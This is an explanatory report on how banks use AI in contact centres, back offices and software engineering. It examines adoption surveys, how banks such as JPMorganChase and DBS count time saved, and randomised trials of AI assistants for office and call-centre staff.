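# AI in bank operations, call centres and software engineering: the productivity evidence and who bears the risks

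## What banks use AI for inside the organisation

Banks have used artificial intelligence (AI) for decades to decide which payments to stop, whom to lend to and what to trade. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT made language models widely known, they have also used AI in everyday operations, where employees answer customers, work through documents and checks, and write software. Most of the productivity gains that banks report come from this operational work. FXC Intelligence, a payments research firm, reviewed the earnings calls and announcements of 13 major banks up to mid-2026. It found consistent, measurable effects largely in support roles and supporting tasks, and little at scale in core banking.

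### One disputed payment, three departments

This report focuses mainly on three departments, all of which can be involved in a disputed card payment. The contact centre answers customers by phone, chat and message. The back office processes payments, accounts, documents, checks and complaints out of the customer's sight. Software engineering builds and maintains the programs the other two use, as well as the customer's banking app.

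Suppose a customer finds a £60 charge from a company whose name she does not recognise and rings the bank. A call handler confirms her identity, looks up the payment, asks whether she still has the card and whether anyone else uses it, and blocks the card if her answers suggest fraud. The handler then opens a case and, after hanging up, writes a note of the call, because the next person to work on the case will have only the record to rely on.

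That person, an investigator in the back office, has to work out what kind of dispute this is. A stolen card number, a parcel that never arrived and a subscription the customer forgot to cancel fall under different card network rules (Visa's or Mastercard's, for example) and need different evidence. Where the rules allow it, the investigator sends a chargeback, a demand that the merchant's bank return the money. The merchant may contest it with a receipt or a delivery record. Somebody then has to read the reply, decide the case, correct the account and write to the customer.

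The engineers maintain the case system, the connection to the card network and the app, though they never speak to her. When the network changes its message formats, they have to update, test and release the code by a fixed date. They may also discover that the unrecognised company was a familiar shop trading under another name, and that showing the shop's name in the app would have prevented the call.

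### From fraud scores to language models and agents

Before the customer picked up the phone, an AI fraud model had already scored the payment while it waited for approval. The model is an example of predictive machine learning. Analysts take a large set of past payments, each marked as genuine or fraudulent, and describe them all by the same measurements: amount, type of merchant, country and minutes since the last purchase. An algorithm then searches for the combination of measurements that best separates the two groups. One common method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The resulting formula estimates the probability that a new payment is fraudulent.

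The bank still has to choose the score at which it acts. If a missed fraud costs it £100 and a wrongly blocked payment costs £5 in calls and irritation, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of fraud, *p*, satisfies 100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* above roughly 4.8%. About twenty in twenty-one payments scoring just above that threshold are genuine. Fraud systems produce so many alerts for people to check partly because a missed fraud costs much more than a false alarm.

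The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them between May and August 2025. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the ten banks using AI for fraud detection relied on established methods such as gradient boosting. None had adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for that purpose. The ECB warned against generalising from so small a sample.

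A fraud model, however, cannot process the letter in which a customer explains what happened, because it takes in a row of numbers and categories and produces a score. Older office automation had a similar limit. Scripts copied fields from one screen to another, and failed when a form had a new layout or a customer wrote the answer in the wrong box.

A language model is an AI system, trained on enormous quantities of text, that can read, summarise and write language and code. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, and it can follow instructions in ordinary language. Bank staff can give it a customer's letter disputing a payment and ask for the date, the merchant and the reason for the dispute, or for a draft reply, without assembling a new set of labelled examples for each request. Engineers often add a search step that finds the relevant pages of the bank's own policies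 and supplies them with the question. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, describes an early case at Morgan Stanley, whose assistant gives financial advisers answers with links to the source documents. Advisers need the links to check the answers, because a language model can produce a fluent but false statement even when it has been given the right page.

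An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out several steps by itself, using other programs. The model receives a goal and a list of available programs, such as the payments database or the case system. It outputs the name of one program and what to look up or change. The surrounding software runs that request and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step. This repeats until the task is complete or a person has to approve something. In the disputed payment, an agent might fetch the transaction, look for earlier purchases from the same merchant, find the network rule that applies and draft the chargeback. A conventional program could do the same only if a programmer had written out every branch in advance, which nobody could do for correspondence that varies from case to case.

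### How many institutions use AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published the newest official figures on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 58% in 2022 and 75% in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had a sample of 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The regulators caution that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit such comparisons.

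The types of AI that firms report using have changed faster than the headline share. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of reported uses. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories do not match exactly, but the increase is too large for the change in category to explain all of it.

Figures for the euro area are similar. In his speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. He said generative AI is now spreading into IT operations (including coding), legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support.

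These percentages depend heavily on who answers. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy; larger firms were more than twice as likely to have adopted it as smaller ones. A firm can also count as using AI if it has a single fraud model or a few software licences. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms in all industries actively used AI, while the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A global survey of financial firms summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* put adoption at around 80%, with a wide gap between firms in early experiments and those that had integrated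 AI across the institution.

Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms, which need not involve the agent changing anything. At 46% of firms, agents executed actions within predefined rules, and at 22% they needed human approval for certain actions. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), which tracks public announcements by 50 banks, classed 31% of the new uses in the first quarter of 2026 as agents, up from 15% a quarter earlier. Banks choose which uses to publicise, so the jump may partly reflect fashion.

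### Assistants, customer contact, documents and code

Banks' operational use of AI falls mostly into four categories. The broadest is the general assistant, a chat program that any employee can use to search internal documents, summarise them or draft text. Sisodia cites JPMorganChase's LLM Suite, which had 200,000 users within eight months of its release in 2024, and Bank of America, which reports that more than 90% of its employees use its internal assistant. Both figures come from the banks themselves, and an employee with an account may rarely use the assistant. All 13 banks in the FXC Intelligence review reported using AI for writing and analysis.

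Banks use two kinds of AI tool for customer contact. Call-handler assistants suggest answers, find information or write the call note while a human deals with the customer. Voice bots and chatbots deal with the customer directly. Surveys often mix the two. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or agents in consumer-facing processes. The common uses listed in EBA (2025) include fraud notifications and help for call-centre staff as well as self-service guidance, so the figure is not the share of banks with a language-model chatbot. In Britain, 16% of the firms in the full survey used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. Simpler chatbots are much older, and 12 of the 13 banks that FXC Intelligence reviewed reported some AI in customer service.

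In the back office, AI extracts data from forms and contracts, compares it with the bank's records, and helps staff sort and investigate alerts. The term "AI" covers both older and newer technology here. FXC Intelligence found that all 13 banks used AI for risk and auditing, where the recent additions mostly review documents for customer identity checks. Eleven used it in payments infrastructure, but the tools that match incoming payments to invoices typically use older machine learning, and most have been running for several years. A bank that lists such a tool among its AI achievements in 2026 may be describing a gain it made years earlier.

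Coding tools suggest lines as a programmer types, explain unfamiliar code, write tests and review changes. As agents, they carry out a written task by changing several files. All 13 banks reported using these tools in much the same way, typically with thousands or tens of thousands of employees at each bank. In the British survey, coding agents and agents for general office productivity were among the most widely deployed types. European data are more limited. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered in the spring, covered 19 uses of AI, from money-laundering checks to chatbots, but not writing software. The closest category was the maintenance of IT systems or cash machines.

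### Why banks attract large claims and automate slowly

AI came up about nine times as often in 13 banks' earnings calls for the last quarter of 2025 as in those a year earlier, according to FXC Intelligence. The UK government's plan describes financial services as "among the best-positioned industries to realise immediate productivity gains". Banks stand to gain because much of their work is reading and writing text, such as policies, emails, contracts, call notes and regulatory filings, and because they have so many employees that small savings per person add up. Saving each of 100,000 employees one hour a week would, in theory, equal about 2,700 full-time jobs.

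Old computer systems add to AI's appeal. Many large banks keep their accounts on decades-old core software, and employees retype data from one system into another. A language model can help a programmer understand the old code, and an agent could take over some of the typing. But the same systems also hinder AI's use, because an agent can act only through connections that somebody has built. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, lists old infrastructure, poor data and scarce talent among the persistent constraints on AI.

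Mistakes in a bank can also be expensive and hard to undo. A wrongly refused refund costs the customer money, and a wrongly approved payment may never be recovered. Sisodia proposes that the authority a bank gives to AI should depend on how serious and reversible the decision is and how well somebody can check it independently. Software may then carry out reversible, easily checked steps within limits, while a person signs off consequential ones and the bank keeps an audit trail of what happened and why. British firms' plans fit this pattern. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year.

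Supervisors also expect a bank to account for what its systems do. Machado argued that a bank which cannot explain a model's behaviour in terms meaningful for decisions "cannot truly control that model", and that risk managers must be able to challenge its outputs and internal auditors to review them. Nobody can trace the billions of numbers inside a language model the way a programmer can trace a fixed rule line by line, so banks add testing, logging and human review, which take up some of the time the tool frees.

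### Productivity when the product is hard to count

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. A call handler who settles 40 customer problems in eight hours settles five an hour. If an AI tool raises the total to 46 in the same time, productivity is 15% higher, provided the problems are no easier than before and stay solved. If six of those customers ring back about the same problem, there is no gain. Labour productivity also leaves out the AI supplier's bill, which a measure covering all inputs would include.

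Bank output is hard to measure because banks don't charge separately for many of their services. For example, a customer pays for a free current account by accepting low interest on her deposit, and the bank earns the difference when it lends the money at a higher rate. Income per employee is a poor measure of productivity because it can rise with interest rates even if nobody works faster or better. The output of fraud and anti-money-laundering teams is also hard to measure because it is largely the losses and crimes they prevent.

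Counting tasks can also mislead. In the example of the disputed £60, if the engineers put the shop's familiar name in the app, the customer never rings. The contact centre then answers one call fewer and the back office closes one case fewer. A bank that measures output in calls and cases would record a decline, although the customer got better service at a lower cost.

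## How banks count the time that AI saves

The general assistants that banks offer to all their staff have no obvious unit of output. Employees use them to translate emails, find rules in the expenses policy and shorten reports. A bank cannot add up these tasks the way it adds up answered calls, so it tends to count hours saved. It asks users how much time they save and multiplies by the number of users. The total can be several times larger than what the bank gains.

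### From a faster task to a saving

Suppose an employee used to spend 50 minutes writing up a client meeting and now spends 20, because the assistant produces the first draft. She has half an hour of released time. For the bank to gain much, many of her colleagues must use the tool too, the half hour must be real, and somebody must do something useful with it. As a share of all working hours:

realised gain = *a* × (*h* ÷ *H*) × *r* × *p*

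Here *a* is the share of staff who use the tool, *h* is the hours each user reports saving per week, and *H* is the length of the working week. The correction for overestimation, *r*, is the fraction of the reported saving that is real, after subtracting the time that the user and her colleagues spend checking and correcting the AI's text. Finally, *p* is the fraction of the released time that becomes extra output or lower spending.

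A hypothetical bank has 10,000 staff on a 40-hour week. Of these, 60% use the assistant and report saving four hours each. The example assumes that half of the reported time is really saved and that the bank puts half of that to use.

| Step | Hours a week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| All staff (10,000 × 40) | 400,000 | 100% |
| Reported saving (6,000 users × 4) | 24,000 | 6% |
| Real saving (half of the reported hours) | 12,000 | 3% |
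| Realised gain (half of the real hours) | 6,000 | 1.5% |

The bank could announce that AI saves 6% of its employees' time, equal to 600 full-time jobs, when the realised gain is 1.5%, equal to 150. This assumes that *r* and *p* are each one half, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Because the two factors are multiplied, uncertainty about them compounds. If each could be between a quarter and three-quarters, the realised gain could be from about 0.4% to 3.4% of employees' time.

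Banks know least about *p*. The economist Alexander Bick and his co-authors estimated that generative AI could have raised US productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and the second half of 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* stresses that this is only a potential gain, because workers may use the saved time to ease up instead of starting the next task. Easing up benefits the employee but adds nothing to output. Even when employees start the next task, the bank's spending falls only if it pays for fewer hours, for example by cutting overtime or leaving a vacancy open. If ten people each save four hours, they have together saved a full working week, but the bank may still need all ten.

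### Four hours a week at JPMorganChase

The best-known figure for an assistant of this kind comes from JPMorganChase's LLM Suite. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told investors in February 2026 that 150,000 people used it every week. Those employees said they saved four hours per day, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears* (2026).

Four hours a day would be half of an eight-hour day, and across 150,000 users it would equal the work of 75,000 full-time employees. But Dimon said "a day" by mistake, and the bank corrected it to "[week]" in the official transcript of JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026). He also said only that employees "think they're saving" the time.

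The reported saving of four hours a week adds up to 600,000 hours a week in total, equivalent to 15,000 full-time jobs. *Letter to Shareholders* (Piepszak, 2026) puts the workforce at more than 320,000, so the saving is a little under 5% of all working hours. This figure is not corrected for overestimation or for saved time that goes unused.

Although the hours saved made headlines, Dimon said the bank leaves them out of its net present value calculations, which weigh a project's future benefits against its cost, because such benefits are "too vague". He also said the bank does not see the four hours as reduced headcount.

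An average saving of four hours across all weekly users at JPMorganChase looks high compared with American survey data. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025) summarises a November 2024 survey in which 20.5% of people who had used generative AI in the past week, and 33.5% of daily users, reported saving four hours or more. However, the models improved a great deal between the survey and Dimon's remarks, and bank employees read and write more than most workers. Both the bank's figure and the survey's rest on people's impressions of their own speed.

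### Five ways to measure the saving

Staff estimates of time saved are the cheapest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. An employee has to imagine how long the task would have taken without AI, and she may never have done it that way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that even software developers overestimated how much AI sped up their work. The people who answer a survey about a new tool are also often the ones who like it, so a bank that applies their average to everyone with a login overstates the saving further.

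Usage logs show who opened the tool and how often, which gives the bank a reliable figure for *a*. At DBS, South-east Asia's largest bank, over 60% of staff were actively using an internal assistant called DBS GPT by February, about seven months after its launch (DBS, 2026). By August more than 70% of its staff used AI, a wider category (Cheong, 2026, *Ask what AI can do for you*). But logs don't record how long the work would have taken without the tool. Comparing tasks done with and without the assistant doesn't solve this problem, because staff tend to use it for easier tasks, which would have been quick anyway.

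In a before-and-after comparison, the bank times the same work before the tool arrives and again some months later. This measures a real change in speed, but any other cause of that change is credited to AI too. DBS's staff costs show how this can mislead. They fell from S$1.54 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to S$1.38 billion in the fourth, as The Business Times' *DBS says AI push is paying off* (2026) reported, while use of DBS GPT was spreading. But the bank's executives said that bonuses were lower after a weaker quarter, and that much of the reduction in headcount came from eliminating duplicate jobs after acquisitions in India and Taiwan.

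A matched control group deals with part of this problem. The bank finds employees who resemble the users but do not have the tool, and compares how the two groups change. Suppose users' time on a meeting note falls from 50 minutes to 38, while the control group's time falls from 50 to 46. Users would have saved four of the twelve minutes anyway, perhaps because of a shorter form, and AI accounts for the other eight.

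Matching can account only for characteristics that the employer has recorded, such as grade and experience, and few employers record enthusiasm. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Generative AI and labour productivity*, a study of programmers at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, found that code output rose by more than 50%, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff. Gambacorta said in a keynote speech on the project that output was measured in lines of code, and a longer program is not necessarily better.

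Random assignment gives the strongest evidence. If the bank chooses at random which employees get the tool, keen and reluctant, fast and slow employees end up in both groups in similar proportions, so any difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the tool. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory experiments from field experiments. In laboratory experiments, recruited participants work under tightly controlled conditions, which makes it easier to isolate the cause of a difference. Field experiments take place in real workplaces and are a better guide to what people do there.

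A randomised trial can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers who record only minutes will miss a fall in quality, and they will learn nothing about *p* if they stop timing when the task ends.

### What randomised trials of office assistants found

The largest trial covered here spanned several industries and was not specific to banks. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) reproduces its abstract. In the six-month trial, half of 6,000 workers received an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Workers who used the tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, a 25% reduction. They also seemed to finish documents moderately faster. Time in meetings did not change significantly, probably because an employee can cut the time she spends on email alone but needs other people's agreement to shorten a meeting.

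Across everyone who received access, including those who never opened the tool, email time fell by 1.4 hours. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. A bank should use this figure to estimate what licences for all its employees will achieve, because some employees will not use them. Multiplying the three-hour reduction among users by the whole staff would give about twice the true effect. If access alone changed nothing, the ratio of 1.4 to 3 implies that a little under half of the workers with access used the tool. Some of the 1.4 hours may have gone into other work that the AI made possible or necessary.

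These results come from the first year after the tool's release. Newer assistants can do much more, including carrying out several steps by themselves, so the size of the effect is probably out of date. The gap between the average user and the average employee with access will persist as long as some employees with access don't use the tool.

Two central banks have run their own experiments. Central banks don't serve retail customers, but their employees read reports, analyse data and write, much as head-office staff do at a commercial bank. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of generative AI on two kinds of work at the Central Bank of Ireland. On a task that required understanding documents, people with AI produced answers that were 17% better and finished 34% faster. On a data analysis task, the quality of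 their work was 12% lower. A staff survey about time saved could not have detected that drop in quality.

Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, ran a field experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia. They gave randomly chosen employees access to generative AI for routine and non-routine workplace tasks. Most participants improved considerably in both quality and efficiency. The less skilled gained most in quality, while the more skilled gained in efficiency. Counting only the hours saved would therefore understate the benefit to less skilled employees.

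Marsal and Perkowski also found that employees in routine jobs gained more from AI than their colleagues did, but spent much of their time on routine tasks, where AI was less effective. In a simulation, the researchers estimated that the bank could raise output by 7.3% by changing how it assigned tasks to employees after giving them AI. A bank that hands out licences without changing anyone's job would forgo that gain, even if its staff report saving many hours.

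A more recent experiment suggests that the effect also depends on users' education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. Participants with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) without the assistant and by 0.139 with it. Time savings measured in a bank's pilot with graduate analysts may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on staff with less formal education. The participants worked alone on a self-contained task that needed no knowledge of a particular firm. Cruces and colleagues accepted this loss of realism to compare education groups that rarely do the same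 job.

These experiments measure AI's effect on a task or on a week's email. None of them measured whether the time saved increased a bank's output, so they provide evidence on the early steps of the calculation but very little on *p*.

### How DBS arrives at S$1 billion

DBS goes further than most banks in using control groups. It publishes a monetary value rather than a count of hours. Its *CIO statement* puts the "economic value" of its data analytics and AI work at about S$1 billion in 2025, up from S$750 million in 2024. The 2025 value came from more than 2,000 models in over 430 uses.

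DBS uses A/B testing to measure each use of AI, according to its chief financial officer, Chng (2025), in *What Markets Value*. The bank sets up a control group without the AI and compares the two groups' results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model selects which of a million customers should see a prompt about a savings product, and the bank withholds the prompts from 100,000 of them. If the customers who can receive prompts bring in S$103 each over the year and the others S$100, the model has added S$3 per customer, or S$2.7 million across the 900,000. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this method excludes the effect of a general rise in deposits, which would lift both groups.

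Adding up hundreds of these results can count the same money more than once. If a customer makes a deposit only because she received two different prompts, separate tests will credit each prompt with the whole deposit. Chng did not explain how DBS treats such overlaps, or whether it subtracts the cost of building and running the models. The total equals about 4% of the bank's 2025 income of S$22.9 billion, but it combines extra revenue, lower costs and avoided losses, so it does not show how much DBS cut its spending.

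The S$1 billion mostly measures the value of AI other than assistants. Tan Su Shan, the chief executive, told analysts that DBS had used A/B testing on "classic AI", and that generative AI and AI agents are harder to measure. A savings prompt has one purpose and affects one customer at a time, whereas employees use DBS GPT for translation, policy questions and many kinds of writing, with no single result to compare. A control group of employees would also be hard to keep separate, because they would still receive emails and reports that their colleagues had written with AI. In February 2026 Tan said the bank was still working out how to measure the value.

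### The case for counting time when no cost falls

Bank executives argue that the time AI saves is worth counting even though it does not reduce spending. National Mortgage News' *Bank of America, JPMorganChase execs report returns on AI* quotes Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorganChase's chief data and analytics officer, as saying that employees gain hours every week but that this "doesn't show up anywhere in an income statement". She suggested that managers ask what they would do with 2,000 more people at no cost. Piepszak, the bank's chief operating officer, wrote that the bank would reinvest the freed capacity in growth. She added that some areas would probably have fewer jobs, but that this was not the goal.

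This reasoning is economically sound. Productivity rises when the same staff do more work, and also when fewer staff do the same amount. A bank that grows by 5% without hiring avoids the cost of extra staff, but that never appears in its accounts as a saving. A flat wage bill alone therefore does not prove that AI achieved nothing, though whether and where such gains do reach the accounts is a separate question.

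Some of the benefit may also have little to do with time. Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management at JPMorganChase, described a tool for control staff who each had to read more than 50 pages, compare them and ask the right questions. The bank began with 200 people and extended the tool to 3,000. She said the work had become safer, less prone to error and less tedious. If she is right, the bank also gains by avoiding mistakes, and a count of hours saved would not include that gain.

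Time saved by AI is harder to use than 2,000 extra people. A manager could assign new employees to a project, but the saved time is split into periods of ten minutes or half an hour across thousands of people who already have jobs, and somebody has to reorganise the work before it amounts to much. A large gain in one task can also produce a much smaller gain overall. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, said AI had made the coding process 20% more productive and that the bank puts the gain into new projects, which he described as going from $4 billion to $4.1 billion without spending the extra $100 million. That is an increase of 2.5%. He did not explain the gap, though writing code is only part of what a technology budget pays for.

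A bank can make its case much stronger by naming in advance the extra output it expects and then checking for it. Tan listed some possible measures, including how quickly DBS opens accounts, how many new customers it attracts and how many customers it serves per employee. By August 2026 she also cited income. In CNA's *DBS CEO says AI is beginning to contribute to fee income growth* (2026), she said AI was helping relationship managers, who look after wealthier and corporate clients, come up with ideas for clients and increase their transactions.

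Fee income also depends on markets. At DBS it had already risen 18% in 2025, led by wealth management, in a year when money was flowing into Singapore and Hong Kong. DBS could use its older method to separate the assistant's effect from that of the markets. It could give the next version of the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its relationship managers for six months and compare the fees each half brings in.

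## AI that helps call-centre staff

Call centres are much easier to measure than head offices, because their systems record how long every contact takes and often whether the customer gets in touch again. Researchers have used these records in large studies of AI assistants for call handlers, though the largest took place outside banking. The assistants make handlers faster, especially new ones, but there is much less evidence that they help handlers solve more customers' problems.

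### One assisted call

When a customer rings about a charge she doesn't recognise, the handler first has to confirm who she is, and a language model does little to speed this up. OCBC, Singapore's second-largest bank, shortens the check by moving calls into its banking app, where the customer has already logged in. The handler then asks security questions only if the customer requests a high-risk transaction.

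As the customer explains the problem, speech-recognition software turns her words into text. This saves no time by itself, but every later step depends on the transcript. If the software transcribes "I didn't authorise it" as "I did authorise it", the assistant will work from the opposite of what she said.

A language model then reads the transcript and identifies what the customer needs, in this case to dispute a card payment. This can spare the handler a few questions. But the customer may have said only that she wants to "stop this payment", which could mean that her card was stolen or that she forgot about a subscription, and a wrong guess brings up the wrong policy.

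Next, the assistant searches the bank's policies. This can save a lot of time during the call, because without the search the handler might put the customer on hold to look up the dispute rules or ask a colleague. Bank of America (2026) reports that its assistant, EricaAssist, delivers guidance in under three seconds. But the search can return an outdated rule, or one for a different type of card.

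The model uses the policy and the transcript to draft an answer or suggest a next step, such as blocking the card and opening a dispute. The handler can use the draft, change it or ignore it. One click can replace a minute of typing in a text chat, but the saving is smaller on the phone because the handler still has to say the words. The handler is the main safeguard against a false answer, but new handlers, who need the suggestions most, are the least likely to notice an error.

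After the call, the model writes the note, which may save the most time. *AI Call Summaries Increase Call Center Productivity*, by the developer jontec, describes a financial technology company whose handlers had to record details of every call for regulatory reasons. This often took 25% of the average call time, or two minutes for an eight-minute call. A mistake in the note can do more lasting harm than a clumsy suggestion during the call, because the customer never sees the note and back-office investigators rely on it.

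Banks already use AI for most of these steps. In 2024, DBS began introducing a tool at its Singapore customer centre that transcribes live calls, searches the bank's knowledge base and drafts replies to written messages, according to Computer Weekly. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a Morgan Stanley tool that gives wealth advisers a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a meeting, tasks that used to take half an hour. Keeping such tools accurate takes work elsewhere in the bank. The researchers argue that the Morgan Stanley tool looks simple to advisers because compliance and technology staff deal with the complexity behind it.

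### A 15% gain in software support

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They studied 5,172 support staff, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The staff worked for a large seller of business software and its subcontractors. The AI assistant, an adapted version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best staff.

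The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. The researchers could so compare handlers who had just received it with others who had not, using data on 3 million chats. Managers decided who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. However, a small pilot in which the company chose the users at random found effects in the same direction.

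Handlers resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant, up 0.30 from 1.97. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gain at nearly 14% in 2023. The average chat shortened by 3.7 minutes, or 8.5%, from 43 minutes, and handlers also ran more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a rise that could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction did not change noticeably.

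A phone handler can talk to only one customer at a time, so a bank would get only part of this gain on its phone lines. If AI shortened calls by the same 8.5%, a fully occupied handler could take about 9% more calls.

Weaker and newer handlers gained most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant gain. Handlers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best handlers' resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate answer instead of writing a better one.

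The time saved also varied with the type of problem. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, which handlers already knew well, by 14% on moderately rare ones, and by 11% on the rarest, where the model had fewer examples to learn from.

### Faster chats at Alibaba, but no fewer repeat contacts

The Chinese company Alibaba ran a larger randomised test on its shopping platform, Taobao. For four weeks in early 2024, it gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen chat handlers and withheld it from 3,045 others. All had less than a year's experience. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.56 million chats from those weeks and the four weeks before. The customers mostly wanted refunds, returns or exchanges, and had already tried a chatbot.

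The assistant proposed a diagnosis and a solution, and handlers used its suggestions in about 22% of chats. Handlers with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, a saving of about five seconds in an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The researchers estimated that using the assistant in every chat, instead of none, would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.18 points.

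Neither access to the assistant nor use of it changed the share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days. The result for access rules out a fall of more than about half a percentage point. Repeat contacts followed 38% of chats, so even a small reduction would have been valuable. If every contact had a 38% chance of leading to another, each problem would take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 1.61, contacts on average. Cutting the chance to 37% would remove 1.6% of all contacts, more than the 1.1% of chat time the assistant saved.

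Ni and colleagues attribute the result partly to the company's rules. The assistant helped handlers recognise a problem and explain the next step, but it gave them no more authority to grant a refund. It also worked mainly at the start of the chat, and handlers needed only 36 seconds on average to identify the problem.

Ratings could still rise because customers got faster replies and had to explain less. Customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures when handlers used the assistant. They rated only about 15% of chats, and did so after the chat ended, often before they could know whether the promised solution would work. Today's models are much better than those in either study and may save more time, but a better model does not help when the handler has no authority to solve the problem.

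The effect also varied widely around the average from one handler to another. The table shows the estimated effect of access to the assistant, with handlers grouped by their customer ratings in the month before the experiment.

| Handlers by earlier rating | Chat duration | Customer rating (1–5) | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −5.7% | +0.81 | No clear change |
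| Second fifth | No clear change | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | −2.3% | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | No clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

Taobao's handlers run several chats at once. Ni and colleagues found that when the highest-rated handlers used the assistant, they took 9% longer to reply and spent longer in other customers' chats before returning to each one. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes. The researchers found little evidence that these handlers had harder cases, received worse suggestions or relied on the AI too heavily. They think disrupted work habits are a likely but unproven explanation.

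Part of the pattern in the table may be chance. Some handlers are in the lowest fifth because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings would tend to recover even without AI. Ratings in the highest fifth would tend to slip for the same reason. Among the lowest-rated handlers with the assistant, average ratings rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect, so the estimate makes no allowance for a natural recovery. The main regressions adjust for differences between handlers and between days, but no adjustment is listed for recovery within each fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data for this problem and found no strong sign of it. They too found slightly lower quality among the best handlers, so a decline at the top is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

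### How bank calls differ

There appears to be no published controlled study of an AI assistant for call handlers in a bank's own call centre. Two further randomised trials are listed on a public register. *Can AI Help Remote Workers?* (2025) covers 500 remote call-centre staff, and *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* covers sales and support staff at a large technology company.

The closest controlled evidence comes from a 2023 study at the phone centre of a large European pension asset manager, reported in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025). The AI analysed recordings of all calls for their topics, time on hold and habits of speech, but did not help during calls. Trainers used the results in regular one-to-one sessions with handlers. Previously, they had picked three calls per handler to review.

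The company introduced the system to its teams at different times. Handlers whose trainers used it cut their handle time by about 60 seconds, or 9%, compared with handlers who did not have it. The reduction was 17% for handlers with less than four months' experience and 7% for the others. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, although customers rated only about 7% of calls. The estimate is less certain than Alibaba's because the study covered only 147 handlers in five teams and did not assign the system at random. The average number of calls per handler did not rise, because customers decide when to ring, but shorter calls left more time for emails and administration.

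Bank handlers also answer many recurring questions and must find the right rule quickly, so they should get some of the same gain in speed. Identity checks would reduce that gain. If the check takes one minute of an eight-minute call, a 10% saving on the other seven minutes shortens the whole call by less than 9%.

As at Alibaba, AI may also fail to reduce repeat contacts at a bank. In the £60 dispute, the handler can open a case but cannot decide on the refund. A faster first call does not bring the money sooner, and the customer may well ring again to ask where it is.

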